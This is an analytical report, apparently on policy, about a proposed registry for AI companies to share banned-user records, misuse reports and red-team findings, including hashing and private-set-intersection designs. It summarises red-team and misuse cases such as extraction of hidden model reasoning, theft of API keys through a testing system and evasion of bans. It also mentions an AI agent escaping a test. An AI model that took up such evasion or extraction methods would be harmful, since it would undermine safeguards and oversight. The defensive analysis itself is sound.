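A shared registry could also conflict with EU competition law. In *Asnef-Equifax* (2006), the Court of Justice considered a register that Spanish lenders used to share information about borrowers. It found that such a register does not in principle restrict competition if the market is not highly concentrated, lenders cannot identify one another from the records, and all lenders can use it on equal terms. An AI registry limited to the Forum's six members might not meet the first and third conditions. The sample person record described earlier would fail the second because it names Company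 A as the contributor. The registry could hide that field from other members and still show it to the person listed, who needs to know where to appeal.

The first lawsuit over safety coordination between AI companies challenges their leaders' public support for a slowdown in AI development. Chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on September 18, 2026, alleging that this support amounted to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press. A ruling on that claim would not decide whether the companies may share records about users. But plaintiffs challenging a registry would have more evidence than public statements, because its logs would show which companies looked up a customer and how soon afterward each closed the account.

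## How much fraud or misuse pooling catches

A pool risks leaks, wrongful bans and new uses of its data, so it is worth having only if it catches people or attacks that its members would otherwise have missed. The Bureau probably does this for life insurers, although its own figures don't show how much fraud it stops. There is less evidence from AI companies, and it favors sharing descriptions of misuse over lists of banned users.

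### What the Bureau's figures measure

The Bureau's detection figures come from Detwiler, its marketing manager, who was promoting its services at the 1998 Society of Actuaries session. He reported that 22 percent of searches brought a reply, which amounted to about 14,300 replies a day. A reply did not necessarily expose an omission, because many of those applicants had presumably disclosed the condition and some replies concerned a different person.

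Bureau reports prompted up to a tenth of the tests and records underwriters ordered, but we can't tell from that how often the extra tests found something an applicant had hidden. An insurer could find out by accepting a random sample of applicants without checking them with the Bureau, then comparing their later claims with everyone else's, but Detwiler cited no such comparison.

Detwiler gave the example of a Texas insurer that had asked the Bureau for alerts about people it had already accepted. One alert led the insurer to investigate a customer and rescind a $1.5 million policy, and the customer died within about three months. Detwiler thought the saving would probably pay for the insurer's membership for 20 years, which works out at $75,000 a year.

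The Bureau cost a little over $20 million a year in total to run. It could have covered that by preventing about 14 claims of the same size a year, or one for every 1.2 to 1.7 million searches. This leaves out what insurers spent following up replies, but 14 claims is few enough that the Bureau very likely prevented at least that many.

Insurers also seemed to think the file was worth paying for, since they checked it for more than 90 percent of medically underwritten policies. But some of the larger insurers had stopped using the alerts because they received more than their staff could follow up. The Bureau was testing a filter that would pass on only the serious alerts.

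Pooling can reveal patterns that a single company can't see, as in the case of the man whose former wife and her son were insuring his life. Insurers had run 26 searches on him by September 1994, about 75 by Thanksgiving and about 100 by Christmas. By the spring, a quarter of the Bureau's members had received an application. Each insurer saw one ordinary request, and only the Bureau could count them all. The insurers that issued the policies had not paid to see the count, so it did not help them.

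None of these figures includes deterrence, which could matter more than detection. An applicant who expects the insurer to check may tell the truth, and that honesty would not appear in a count of alerts. But a pool can deter only people who know about it, and the 1999 poll suggests that most Americans did not know they dealt with the Bureau. An AI registry would likewise deter hardly anyone if its operators kept it quiet.

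### Why the same applicant matters

The Bureau depends on dishonest applicants applying to more than one member under the same name. Detwiler said that someone who thinks they have fooled one insurer "just does it again". A false name would usually defeat the fraud, because the beneficiary has to prove who died before the insurer pays. The second insurer can check the Bureau's warning with a medical examination. Members handle nearly the whole market, so an applicant has few other places to apply.

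Unlike an insurance applicant, someone who asks a chatbot to draft a ransom letter gets the letter at once and never has to make a claim under the name on the account. Unusual activity is also harder to spot among AI users, because a person with accounts at four AI companies may just be comparing them, whereas 150 life insurance applications from one person are clearly suspicious.

A rough calculation shows how much a shared registry depends on stable identity. Anthropic analyzed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Suppose each belonged to a different person, 2 percent of the bans were mistakes, and half of the people then tried another company in the pool. Suppose also that the registry recognized only one in five of the abusers, because they often changed their details, but all of the wrongly banned people, because they kept using their own email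 addresses and phone numbers.

The registry would then match about 82 abusers and 8 innocent people. If the second company would soon have caught half of the abusers anyway, the registry would add about 41 catches. All these numbers except the count of 832 are invented, but innocent people should generally make up a larger share of the matches (about 9 percent here) than of the list (2 percent), because only abusers have a reason to disguise themselves.

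### People who use several AI models

Some people who misuse AI use more than one company's models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company was increasingly banning such people. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) describes a group that used ChatGPT to refine an automated phishing system it wanted to run on DeepSeek, a Chinese model. DeepSeek's developer does not belong to the Frontier Model Forum, so it would not have received a warning through a registry limited to the Forum's members.

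Two companies identifying the same actor does not prove that pooling would have helped. OpenAI confirmed to Axios that it had previously disrupted an actor that Anthropic had recently flagged. OpenAI had acted against that actor itself, so a shared record might only have saved it some time.

A case in Kenya is better evidence. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI told Anthropic about repeat offenders on OpenAI's platform, and that Anthropic then investigated and found an account on its own service. The user was producing political posts in batches of 50 and asking Claude, Anthropic's model, to make them look like the views of ordinary Kenyans. The tip clearly led Anthropic to the account, but Anthropic rated the campaign's reach at the lowest of six levels and found that it had not influenced any real people.

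Anthropic also described a much larger scam that no single AI company could see in full. A studio in China ran more than 20 dating apps that it claimed were fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas talked with at least 25,000 people. Claude wrote the personas' messages. The studio also paid real people to make video calls and reassure suspicious users, and another company's model suggested replies for them. A third model edited the profile pictures.

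The instructions to Claude looked like ordinary role-play, and no single conversation revealed the deception or how the studio made money from it. An image company would have seen even less, since there is nothing obviously wrong with editing a portrait. Anthropic shared what it knew with the other companies and worked with them to disrupt the scam. A list of banned users might have arrived too late, because the studio was using all the models at once. The other companies mainly needed to know how the scam worked.

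### How banned users carry on

Banned users often come back. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave virologists in unsupported countries covert access to leading models. The company worked with partners to take down the networks that disguised the traffic, and it shared its findings with the affected AI companies and with governments. The operator was back within days, and within weeks was using consumer subscriptions registered to new identities to develop the platform.

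Many actors use several accounts without waiting for a ban. One man in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news. When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 accounts that it attributed to the Chinese company Alibaba, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool of accounts. OpenAI (2025) described a Russian-speaking operator who managed several ChatGPT accounts through proxies. A registry might record all of these accounts and still not recognize the next one the same actor uses.

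Some attackers use other people's accounts. One French-speaking hacker attacked European political organizations for a month using only stolen keys, the codes that let customers' software use an AI model. The AI company's logs would have shown this activity under the accounts of the customers who owned the keys. If the company had filed a registry report without noticing the theft, the report would have named those customers instead of the hacker.

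Attackers do leave some lasting traces, however. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes at least one email address used to register for ChatGPT that had reportedly also sent phishing messages. Anthropic traced a reseller's logins to proxies that a previously banned group of accounts had also used. Computers and web addresses can therefore be easier to recognize than people. But that reseller served more than a dozen unrelated customers, so a match on its proxies would have revealed little about what any one customer was doing.

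Other people move to models that no company can take away from them. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused, but the user later asked it to edit status reports suggesting that the campaign had gone ahead without it. The wider operation ran AI models, especially Chinese ones, on its own computers.

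The same happened with a surveillance system that monitors about 25 million SIM cards for Mali's intelligence service. A consultant used Claude to build the software, but the finished system runs on local models. Anthropic could ban the consultant and stop further work on the code, but the ban did not affect the system already in use.

Pushing people toward weaker models can still reduce harm. A researcher planning risky experiments on bird flu used only Anthropic's weakest models, because the safeguards on the stronger ones block such work. Anthropic judged that the researcher got much less help as a result. A registry could have the same effect if it kept someone away from every leading model, though the benefit would shrink as freely available models improved.

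### What Lantern has measured

Lantern, the platforms' child-safety exchange, publishes the closest thing to a measurement of what pooling catches. Its totals cover action that companies took because of a shared warning, beyond what the company that sent the warning had already done. The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from the Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2024* and *Lantern transparency report 2025*, and the 2023 figures are the three-year totals minus those two years.

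| Companies took action against | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 30,989 | 102,082 | 31,504 |
| Web addresses | 389 | 135,077 | 27,646 |
| Images, videos and other content | 1,293 | 7,048 | 17,778 |

Between 2024 and 2025 the number of accounts fell by 69 percent, even though the number of companies that met Lantern's standard for active participation rose from 12 to 23 and more of them reported results. The Tech Coalition warns that year-to-year changes partly reflect how companies track their results. Reporting is also voluntary, so the totals are minimums. Still, a registry's membership can grow much faster than its measured benefit.

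The age of the warnings may be part of the explanation. The Tech Coalition wants companies to send more recent warnings, because older ones tend to concern abuse that the recipient has already found and dealt with. It also wants to reverse a decline in warnings that contain account information. Only 6,941 of the 983,602 signals that companies shared in 2025 (0.7 percent) contained such information. Nearly all the rest were web addresses and hashes.

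Those few account signals made up 96 percent of the signals about grooming and about sextortion, in which abusers threaten to expose sexual images. In these cases, a username can lead a company to the abuser even before there is a known image for a hash to match.

In one case, Meta shared signals about a man who was distributing abuse material and seemed to be paying for access to children. The payments company Block used those signals to find 18 connected accounts on its Cash App service. Without them, Block would have struggled to link the payments to abuse. In another case, a warning from the video platform Twitch led Meta to a man who appeared to be a coach at a children's football academy in Britain, and the police arrested him.

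These are stronger results than any AI company has reported from sharing, and a few such cases could justify the program. But the yearly totals don't show how many of these accounts the companies would soon have found on their own. They also count accounts rather than people, and one person may have several. For example, the gaming platform Roblox used signals from Meta to find other accounts belonging to a user it had already banned for child exploitation.

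Lantern also has an easier task than an AI registry would. Someone who grooms children has to go where the children are and keep an account long enough to win their trust, and someone who sells abuse material needs a way to receive money. Most people who misuse a chatbot don't need a long-lasting account, access to victims on the platform, or a way to receive money. Lantern's AI-related signals, which rose from 327 in 2024 to 5,641 in 2025, were all web addresses. Most led to apps that create fake nude images, so they identified tools rather than their users.

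Acting on signals also takes staff, as the larger insurers found with the Bureau's alerts. In 2025 only five of Lantern's 31 companies connected to it through software, while 22 used a manual interface and four had not finished setting up access. BSR, a consultancy that assessed the program's effect on human rights, noted that companies need dedicated staff to use the signals and warned that legal pressure might lead them to act on signals automatically. A small AI company could easily join a registry and get very little from it.

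### Which records help most

Among AI companies, the evidence of benefit is strongest for sharing misuse reports. Besides the Kenyan tip and the dating apps, Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal who tricked an AI vendor's testing system into handing over its keys to several companies' models. A follow-up campaign from the same computers attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, with small changes to one successful method. A description of that method could have protected the companies attacked later, even if nobody knew the attacker's name, provided it reached them within hours.

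This evidence consists of a few cases that the companies chose to publish, and it is better support for sharing information than for a central registry. Anthropic does not say that OpenAI's tip went through a shared database. Another Anthropic investigation, into Russian propaganda in the Central African Republic, began with a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, an investigative project outside the industry.

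A central store becomes more useful when a company can't tell which others need its warning. Insurers had this problem because none of them knew which of several hundred competitors an applicant would try next. An AI industry with dozens of companies that attackers might target would have it too, whereas six companies can email one another.

The case for person records would be stronger if AI companies verified more of their customers' identities. Anthropic can now require proof of identity when it sees signs of abuse, such as someone reselling access to Claude. If verification let the registry in the earlier example recognize four in five abusers instead of one in five, the registry would add about 163 catches instead of 41. Mistakes would fall from about 9 percent of matches to less than 3 percent.

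But criminals can get around identity checks too. The one who attacked the AI companies also automated sign-ups, including the identity checks, on exchanges and marketplaces, and saved the approved accounts for later. In a related scheme, victims completed a genuine identity check on a copied website while the criminal captured their documents and the approved session. A verified record could therefore name a victim, and other companies would be more inclined to believe it because it was verified.

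Red-team findings avoid the identity problem because fixing a weakness stops everyone who relies on it. Anthropic found that two Chinese developers, Moonshot and DeepSeek, had used the same trick to recover the hidden reasoning behind Claude's answers. Fixing the weakness would have stopped both, whereas putting Moonshot on a list would not have stopped DeepSeek.

Sharing such findings could also help the companies with the weakest safeguards, which are the ones determined users turn to. Zhipu, another Chinese developer, tried to copy the hacking skills of Anthropic's Fable model but gave up because of the model's safeguards. Zhipu's staff then switched to an older Claude model and to another American company's leading model because they thought those had weaker safeguards.

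So there are good reasons to expect that sharing red-team findings helps, but hardly any public evidence that it does. The Frontier Model Forum says that the information its members exchanged "has supported firms' efforts" to make their models safer. That could be true whether members fixed a hundred serious weaknesses or only read one another's reports. The Forum could settle much of the question, without revealing any jailbreaks, by publishing how many of the shared ones worked on the recipient's model, how many of those were new to the recipient, and how many the recipient then fixed.

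## Designs that limit what a breach exposes

The design of a shared file can limit what a thief gets from it. MIB relies partly on its secret codes, which it says "can be thought of as a form of encrypting".

### Why the Bureau's codes are weak protection

Encryption depends on a key, a long random number that the owner can store away from the data and replace if it leaks. The Bureau's code list instead gives each condition a fixed code, and underwriters at roughly 360 insurers need the list to do their jobs. MIB says it has protected the list as a trade secret since 1902. But a thief could get a copy through one careless member, and the Bureau could not replace the list without recoding millions of records.

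A thief with enough time might be able to decode some of the file without the code list. The list had only about 220 codes in 1998, and some conditions are much more common than others, so the most frequent codes probably stand for things like high blood pressure. Someone who already knew the medical histories of a few people in the file could work out more codes.

The codes also don't hide who an entry is about. In the physician's entry from the 1970s, a reader without the list could still make out a birth date, a state and perhaps an occupation. The codes do help against casual readers, such as a clerk who glances at a screen. MIB's other security measures presumably provide most of the protection against thieves.

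Secret codes would protect an AI registry even less, because a name on a list of banned users already reveals the most damaging fact.

### Keeping less, for less time

A registry can limit what a breach exposes by not collecting sensitive data. Lantern, the platforms' child-safety exchange, bars passport and Social Security numbers, information about jobs and schooling, and sensitive personal characteristics, according to BSR's *Tech Coalition Human Rights Impact Assessment*. BSR warned that a leak from Lantern could expose people to vigilante attacks, and it saw no sure way to repair the harm once private information was out.

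An AI registry could describe a person's misuse in a separate report and keep little more than a phone number and a category in the person's own record. The theft of P3's crime tips did so much harm partly because the tips combined names with detailed accusations.

But leaving out fields makes mistaken identity more likely. Phone companies give old numbers to new customers, so a record with only a phone number may come to describe the wrong person. Adding an email address would reveal many of these mistakes but also give a thief more data.

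A registry's operators can later relax a ban on collecting certain data. When Lantern began, it barred all information about children or teenagers except hashes of known abuse images. BSR advised against changing this unless evidence showed that companies needed more. In 2025 the Tech Coalition introduced a procedure for sharing signals about minors who were themselves the main abusers. Companies must take extra care to verify that sharing is necessary, and the signal goes only to the company directly concerned. The precautions are sensible and companies were detecting more such cases, but the registry now holds data that its founders had excluded.

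Automatic deletion limits how many records a thief can steal. If members add 10,000 person records a year and each expires after two years, as in Company A's sample entry, a breach will expose about 20,000. Without deletion, it would expose 100,000 after ten years. However, deletion also erases the records of persistent abusers, and it achieves little if members keep their own copies. Lantern's deletion rule is fairly strict. When companies removed 44,210 signals in 2025, the Tech Coalition kept only each signal's type and removal date.

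Deletion can't help people whose records have already been stolen. Gegenhuber, Frenzel and colleagues (2025), in *Hey there! You are using WhatsApp*, checked phone numbers scraped from Facebook about six years earlier and found that about half still belonged to active WhatsApp accounts.

### Why plain hashing fails

Company A's sample record contains identifiers "in a scrambled form that other members can match but not read". The usual method is hashing, a calculation that turns a phone number into a fixed string of characters. The same number always gives the same string, so companies can compare strings, but the calculation is hard to reverse.

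A thief who can't reverse the hash can still recover phone numbers by hashing every possible number and checking which results match the stolen strings. There are ten billion possible ten-digit numbers, so a computer that calculates a billion hashes a second can try them all in ten seconds.

That speed is realistic. In *Contact Discovery in Mobile Messengers*, Hagen, Weinert and colleagues used a consumer graphics card to go through 118 billion possible mobile numbers from around the world in two to five minutes, using a common hash called SHA-256.

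The FTC's *No, hashing still doesn't make your data anonymous* (2024) warns companies not to claim that hashing makes personal data anonymous. In one case, the FTC alleged that the counseling service BetterHelp had sent Facebook the hashed email addresses of its visitors, knowing that Facebook would work out who they were. Facebook then allegedly used the information to target ads at people seeking therapy.

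Websites protect hashed passwords by mixing a different random value into each one. A registry can't do that, because two companies would get different strings for the same customer and never find a match. It can instead use a deliberately slow hash, such as bcrypt or Argon2. Hagen and colleagues cite tests in which a graphics card made 2,900 guesses a second against bcrypt and 2.6 against Argon2. Trying every ten-digit number against Argon2 would take one card about 120 years, but a thief who rented a thousand cards would need about six weeks.

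A secret key gives much stronger protection. If the operator mixes a random 128-bit key into every hash, a thief who has only the hashes must also guess the key. Trying all of the roughly 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible keys would take around 10²² years at a billion guesses a second.

If the thief also gets the key, the time falls back to ten seconds. So the operator shouldn't give every member a copy of the key or store it beside the data. A separate, well-guarded machine could hold the key and do the hashing for all members.

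### Search-only access

The operator can also keep the hashes to itself and only answer searches. A member submits a phone number and learns whether there is a match. Members can't download the file, but without a limit on searches, a thief can rebuild it one number at a time.

WhatsApp had this problem because it lets people check which of their contacts have accounts. Gegenhuber and colleagues used this feature to check more than 100 million phone numbers an hour from a single university server. They found 3.5 billion accounts before WhatsApp set effective limits.

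WhatsApp now limits how many different people an account can look up over its lifetime. Counting different people works better than counting searches because honest users mostly look up the same contacts repeatedly.

| What the thief has | Speed | Time to test every ten-digit number |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hashes | 1 billion a second | 10 seconds |
| bcrypt hashes | 2,900 a second | 40 days |
| Argon2 hashes | 2.6 a second | About 120 years |
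| Search access at the rate WhatsApp allowed | 100 million an hour | About 4 days |
| Search access limited to 1,000 numbers a day | 1,000 a day | About 27,000 years |

A limit of 1,000 checks a day would be too low for a company that checked a million new customers daily. If the limit were a million, a thief with that company's account could check all of the roughly 506 million possible US mobile numbers in under a year and a half.

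Companies could accept a much lower limit if they searched only for accounts they already suspected. They would miss banned users who behave well at first, but the search log would no longer list all their customers, and fewer innocent people would come up as matches.

The operator could also plant decoy phone numbers that belong to nobody, as Hagen and colleagues suggest for messaging apps. A member whose search matches a decoy is probably testing numbers at random, though it may have mistyped one.

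These designs don't stop an employee from looking up one former partner. To guard against that, the operator needs logs and a rule like the Bureau's, which lets insurers search only when they have a genuine application or claim.

### Comparing lists without revealing them

Private set intersection lets two companies find the people their lists have in common without showing each other the rest. Suppose Company A has banned four people, a, b, c and d, and Company B wants to check six customers, a, c, e, f, g and h. These lists come from an example in *Private Set Intersection* (2019). The steps below follow a simple method described in *Assessing Disease Exposure Risk with Location Data* (2020), with small numbers so that a reader can check the arithmetic.

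1. Both companies use the same public rule to turn each phone number into a starting number. Here a, b, c, d, e, f, g and h become 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 9, 12 and 13.
2. Each company chooses a secret key. Company A chooses 3 and Company B chooses 5. To scramble a number, a company raises it to the power of its key, divides by 23 and keeps the remainder.
3. Company A scrambles its four numbers and sends Company B the results: 8, 4, 18 and 9.
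4. Company B scrambles its six numbers and sends Company A the results: 9, 12, 16, 8, 18 and 4.
5. Company A scrambles Company B's results again with its own key and returns them in the same order: 16, 3, 2, 6, 13 and 18.
6. Company B scrambles Company A's results again with its own key and gets 16, 12, 3 and 8.
7. Company B compares the two lists. Both contain 16 and 3, which are in the first and second places on its own list, so customers a and c are the matches.

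The method works because the order of scrambling doesn't matter. Both (2³)⁵ and (2⁵)³ equal 2¹⁵. Company B learns that Company A has banned a and c, and that two other people are on the list, but not who they are. Company A learns only that Company B checked six people. Anyone could guess the keys in this example, so real systems use far larger numbers.

This design needs no central store, so it avoids the extra risk of a hub in the earlier breach calculation. Six companies would need a manageable 15 pairwise connections, but 120 would need 7,140. The amount of data is not much of an obstacle. Hagen and colleagues cite a version that would require every WhatsApp user to download about eight gigabytes to check against two billion accounts. At the same rate, a registry of 60,000 people would require about a quarter of a megabyte.

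The secrecy also protects a dishonest member. Company A can't tell whether the six people Company B is checking are customers or journalists, and Hagen and colleagues point out that the technique does not stop someone from submitting every possible phone number. Company A would have to limit the length of the lists it accepts.

The basic method also finds only exact matches, as *Privacy-preserving record linkage using local sensitive hash and private set intersection* (2022) notes. An abuser with a new phone number and email address would escape, as with any form of hashing. The method doesn't protect the people who do match either, so someone Company A banned by mistake is as exposed to Company B as a real extortionist. *DP-PSI* (2022) tries to address this limitation.

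*Controlled Data Sharing for Collaborative Predictive Blacklisting* (2015) describes two variants for organizations that want to share lists of attackers. One reveals only the number of matches between two lists, and the other also shares the record attached to each match. Before anyone builds a registry, OpenAI and Anthropic, for instance, could use the first variant to find out how many of the people one had banned also had accounts with the other, without naming any of them. If the number were close to zero, a shared list of people would not be worth its risks. The companies would need to compare long lists, because a count for a list of one person would reveal whether that person is on the other company's list.

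### Leaving the records where they are

In an index-only registry, each company keeps its own records, and the hub stores only a keyed hash of the phone number and a pointer to the company that has the record. After a match, Company B asks Company A for its evidence. The Bureau has long worked partly this way, since insurers can ask for the details behind a code.

A thief who copied the index would get no conversations or explanations. Corrections would also be easier, because if Company A reversed a ban on appeal, it could remove the pointer and other companies would no longer find the entry. Companies that had already acted on the entry would still need to be told, so the hub would have to keep a record of matches for a while.

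The weak point is the follow-up. Insurers often complained about slow answers, and Company A has little reason to spend staff time helping a competitor. The operator could suspend an entry if its contributor doesn't answer within, say, five days. That would let some abusers through, but without it a busy reviewer would be left with an unexplained accusation and be tempted to believe it.

This is probably the best design for person records if many companies take part, though a leaked index could still show that several of them had banned the same person.

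### Handling red-team findings

Hashing is no use for a jailbreak because the recipient has to read the text to test it. The main design choice is therefore who gets the working attack and when.

Company A could share a fix or a detector instead of the attack. In the earlier example, it might send other companies a filter that recognizes long conversations drifting toward extortion. They would gain some protection without storing the text that beat Company A's safeguards. But they could not check whether their own models had the weakness, and a filter built for one model may work badly on another. Anyone who stole the filter could also test new attacks against it until one got through.

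Alternatively, Company A's testers could try the attack on competitors' models and send the full text only to companies whose models fail. In the example, the attack worked on one of three competitors, so one company would receive it instead of three. The other two might still have the failed attempts in their logs unless they agreed to delete them.

Telling the affected developer first works only if the developer responds. Gegenhuber and colleagues told Meta, WhatsApp's owner, in September 2024 that parts of the service seemed to have little or no limit on searches. They received mostly generic replies for almost a year. In August 2025 they sent Meta their paper and a publication date. Meta arranged a call a few days before that date, the researchers agreed to delay publication, and the fixes were working by early October. Before publishing, the researchers also deleted the data they had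 collected. A registry should probably set a deadline too, and warn other members when it passes even if the developer has done nothing. The warning should leave out the attack if nobody can fix the weakness.

Tiered access lets every member read a summary while only a few people can open the full text. Suppose each authorized account has a 0.1 percent chance of being hijacked in a year. If six companies each authorize 50 people, the chance that a thief takes over at least one account is about 26 percent. If each authorizes only three, the chance is under 2 percent. These figures are invented, but a thief did steal restricted bug reports from Mozilla through one person's reused password. But if only three people at each company have access, repairs may stall when they are busy or away.

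The most dangerous findings could stay on a computer with no network connection, where neither a remote intruder nor an AI agent that escaped from a test could reach them. But developers could not easily run the findings against each new model, and an expert might have to travel to read them. Keeping findings offline makes sense for a lasting weakness in biology, where speed matters less because nobody has a fix, but it would be a poor way to handle a jailbreak that engineers could repair within a week.

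Giving each member a copy with slightly different wording helps to identify a leaker. If the text has seven places where the operator can choose between two wordings, there are 128 versions, enough to give each of 120 members a unique copy. Members who know a leak can be traced to them have a reason to be careful. But a leaker can ask an AI model to rewrite the text, and small changes in wording may stop a jailbreak from working. Marking copies also cannot recall an attack once it has leaked.

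Deleting findings after repair would do little to limit what a breach exposes, because the attacks that still work would stay in the registry. In the earlier example of a registry that receives 20 findings a week, members would have contributed 2,080 after two years, of which about 316 still worked. Deleting the other 1,764 would leave a thief with all the working attacks. Deletion would still help where a repair was only partial, or where people continued to run an old version of a model. Developers also use old attacks to check that a new model hasn't brought back an old weakness, but they could keep those tests themselves and leave only a summary in the registry.

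### Rules against new uses

Encryption keeps outsiders from reading the records, but mission creep usually starts with insiders, who already have permission to search them. Storing less gives insiders less to reuse for other purposes. Any further protection has to come from rules that members cannot easily change.

The Frontier Model Forum already has a closed list of permitted uses, but vague definitions would weaken it. BSR warned that Lantern could expand without any change in its stated purpose because companies disagree about what counts as grooming. For example, under political pressure a company might classify material about transgender health as a danger to children and share it. "Cyber misuse" is similarly vague and could cover both a criminal and a researcher who tests systems with permission. An AI registry would therefore need strict criteria for both entries and uses, and someone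 outside the membership should have to approve changes to them.

Outside audits are less common than internal ones. MIB requires its member insurers to audit themselves every year and conducts its own field audits, but those insurers own MIB. When Lantern launched, the Tech Coalition said it had carried out 9 of BSR's 19 recommendations and would explore whether privacy law allowed outside audits. Its 2025 report describes yearly compliance reviews by the Coalition and further BSR studies of particular kinds of sharing, which are useful but don't measure how many entries are wrong.

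An auditor could estimate the registry's error rate with fairly little work. If a random sample of 300 entries contained no mistakes, the auditor could be about 95 percent confident that the true error rate was below 1 percent. This would be far better evidence than MIB's figure, which covers only people who asked for their files. But the auditor would need to see the original evidence, which would give a few more people access to sensitive records.

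Publishing counts takes little effort and would let outsiders notice if the registry grew. Lantern reports how many signals of each type companies share and delete. An AI registry could also publish the number of searches, matches, account closures, successful appeals and government requests. Lantern's members must disclose any government request or attempt to gain access within 14 days. They also promise to challenge such attempts, but they would still have to obey a valid court order. Collecting little data and deleting it on time is more reliable, because the operator can't hand over what it no longer has.

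A sunset date would close the registry and delete its records after perhaps three years unless an outside panel renewed it. To get a renewal, the members would have to show what the registry had caught, and new uses could not accumulate by default. Some companies might hesitate to build software for a system that could disappear, and the panel might renew it out of habit. Even so, a sunset date answers Goldman's warning most directly, because the registry's supporters would have to justify keeping it, rather than its critics having to justify closing it.

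| Record | Suggested design | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Person record | Evidence stays with the contributor. The hub holds an index of keyed hashes, limits searches and deletes entries after two years | Someone with a member's account can look up chosen people, and other companies may copy a wrongful ban |
| Misuse report | All members can read it, but it leaves out account details and victims' names | Readers may recognize a victim, and a thief may learn a method that works |
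| Red-team finding that companies can fix | Affected developers get the attack first. Others get a summary and, where possible, a detector. The hub deletes the attack after a tested repair | The attack may leak before the repair, or a variation may still work afterward |
| Red-team finding that nobody can fix | The hub holds only a summary. The full text stays offline, and a few named people can read it | One of those people may leak it, someone else may discover it, and defenders will work more slowly |
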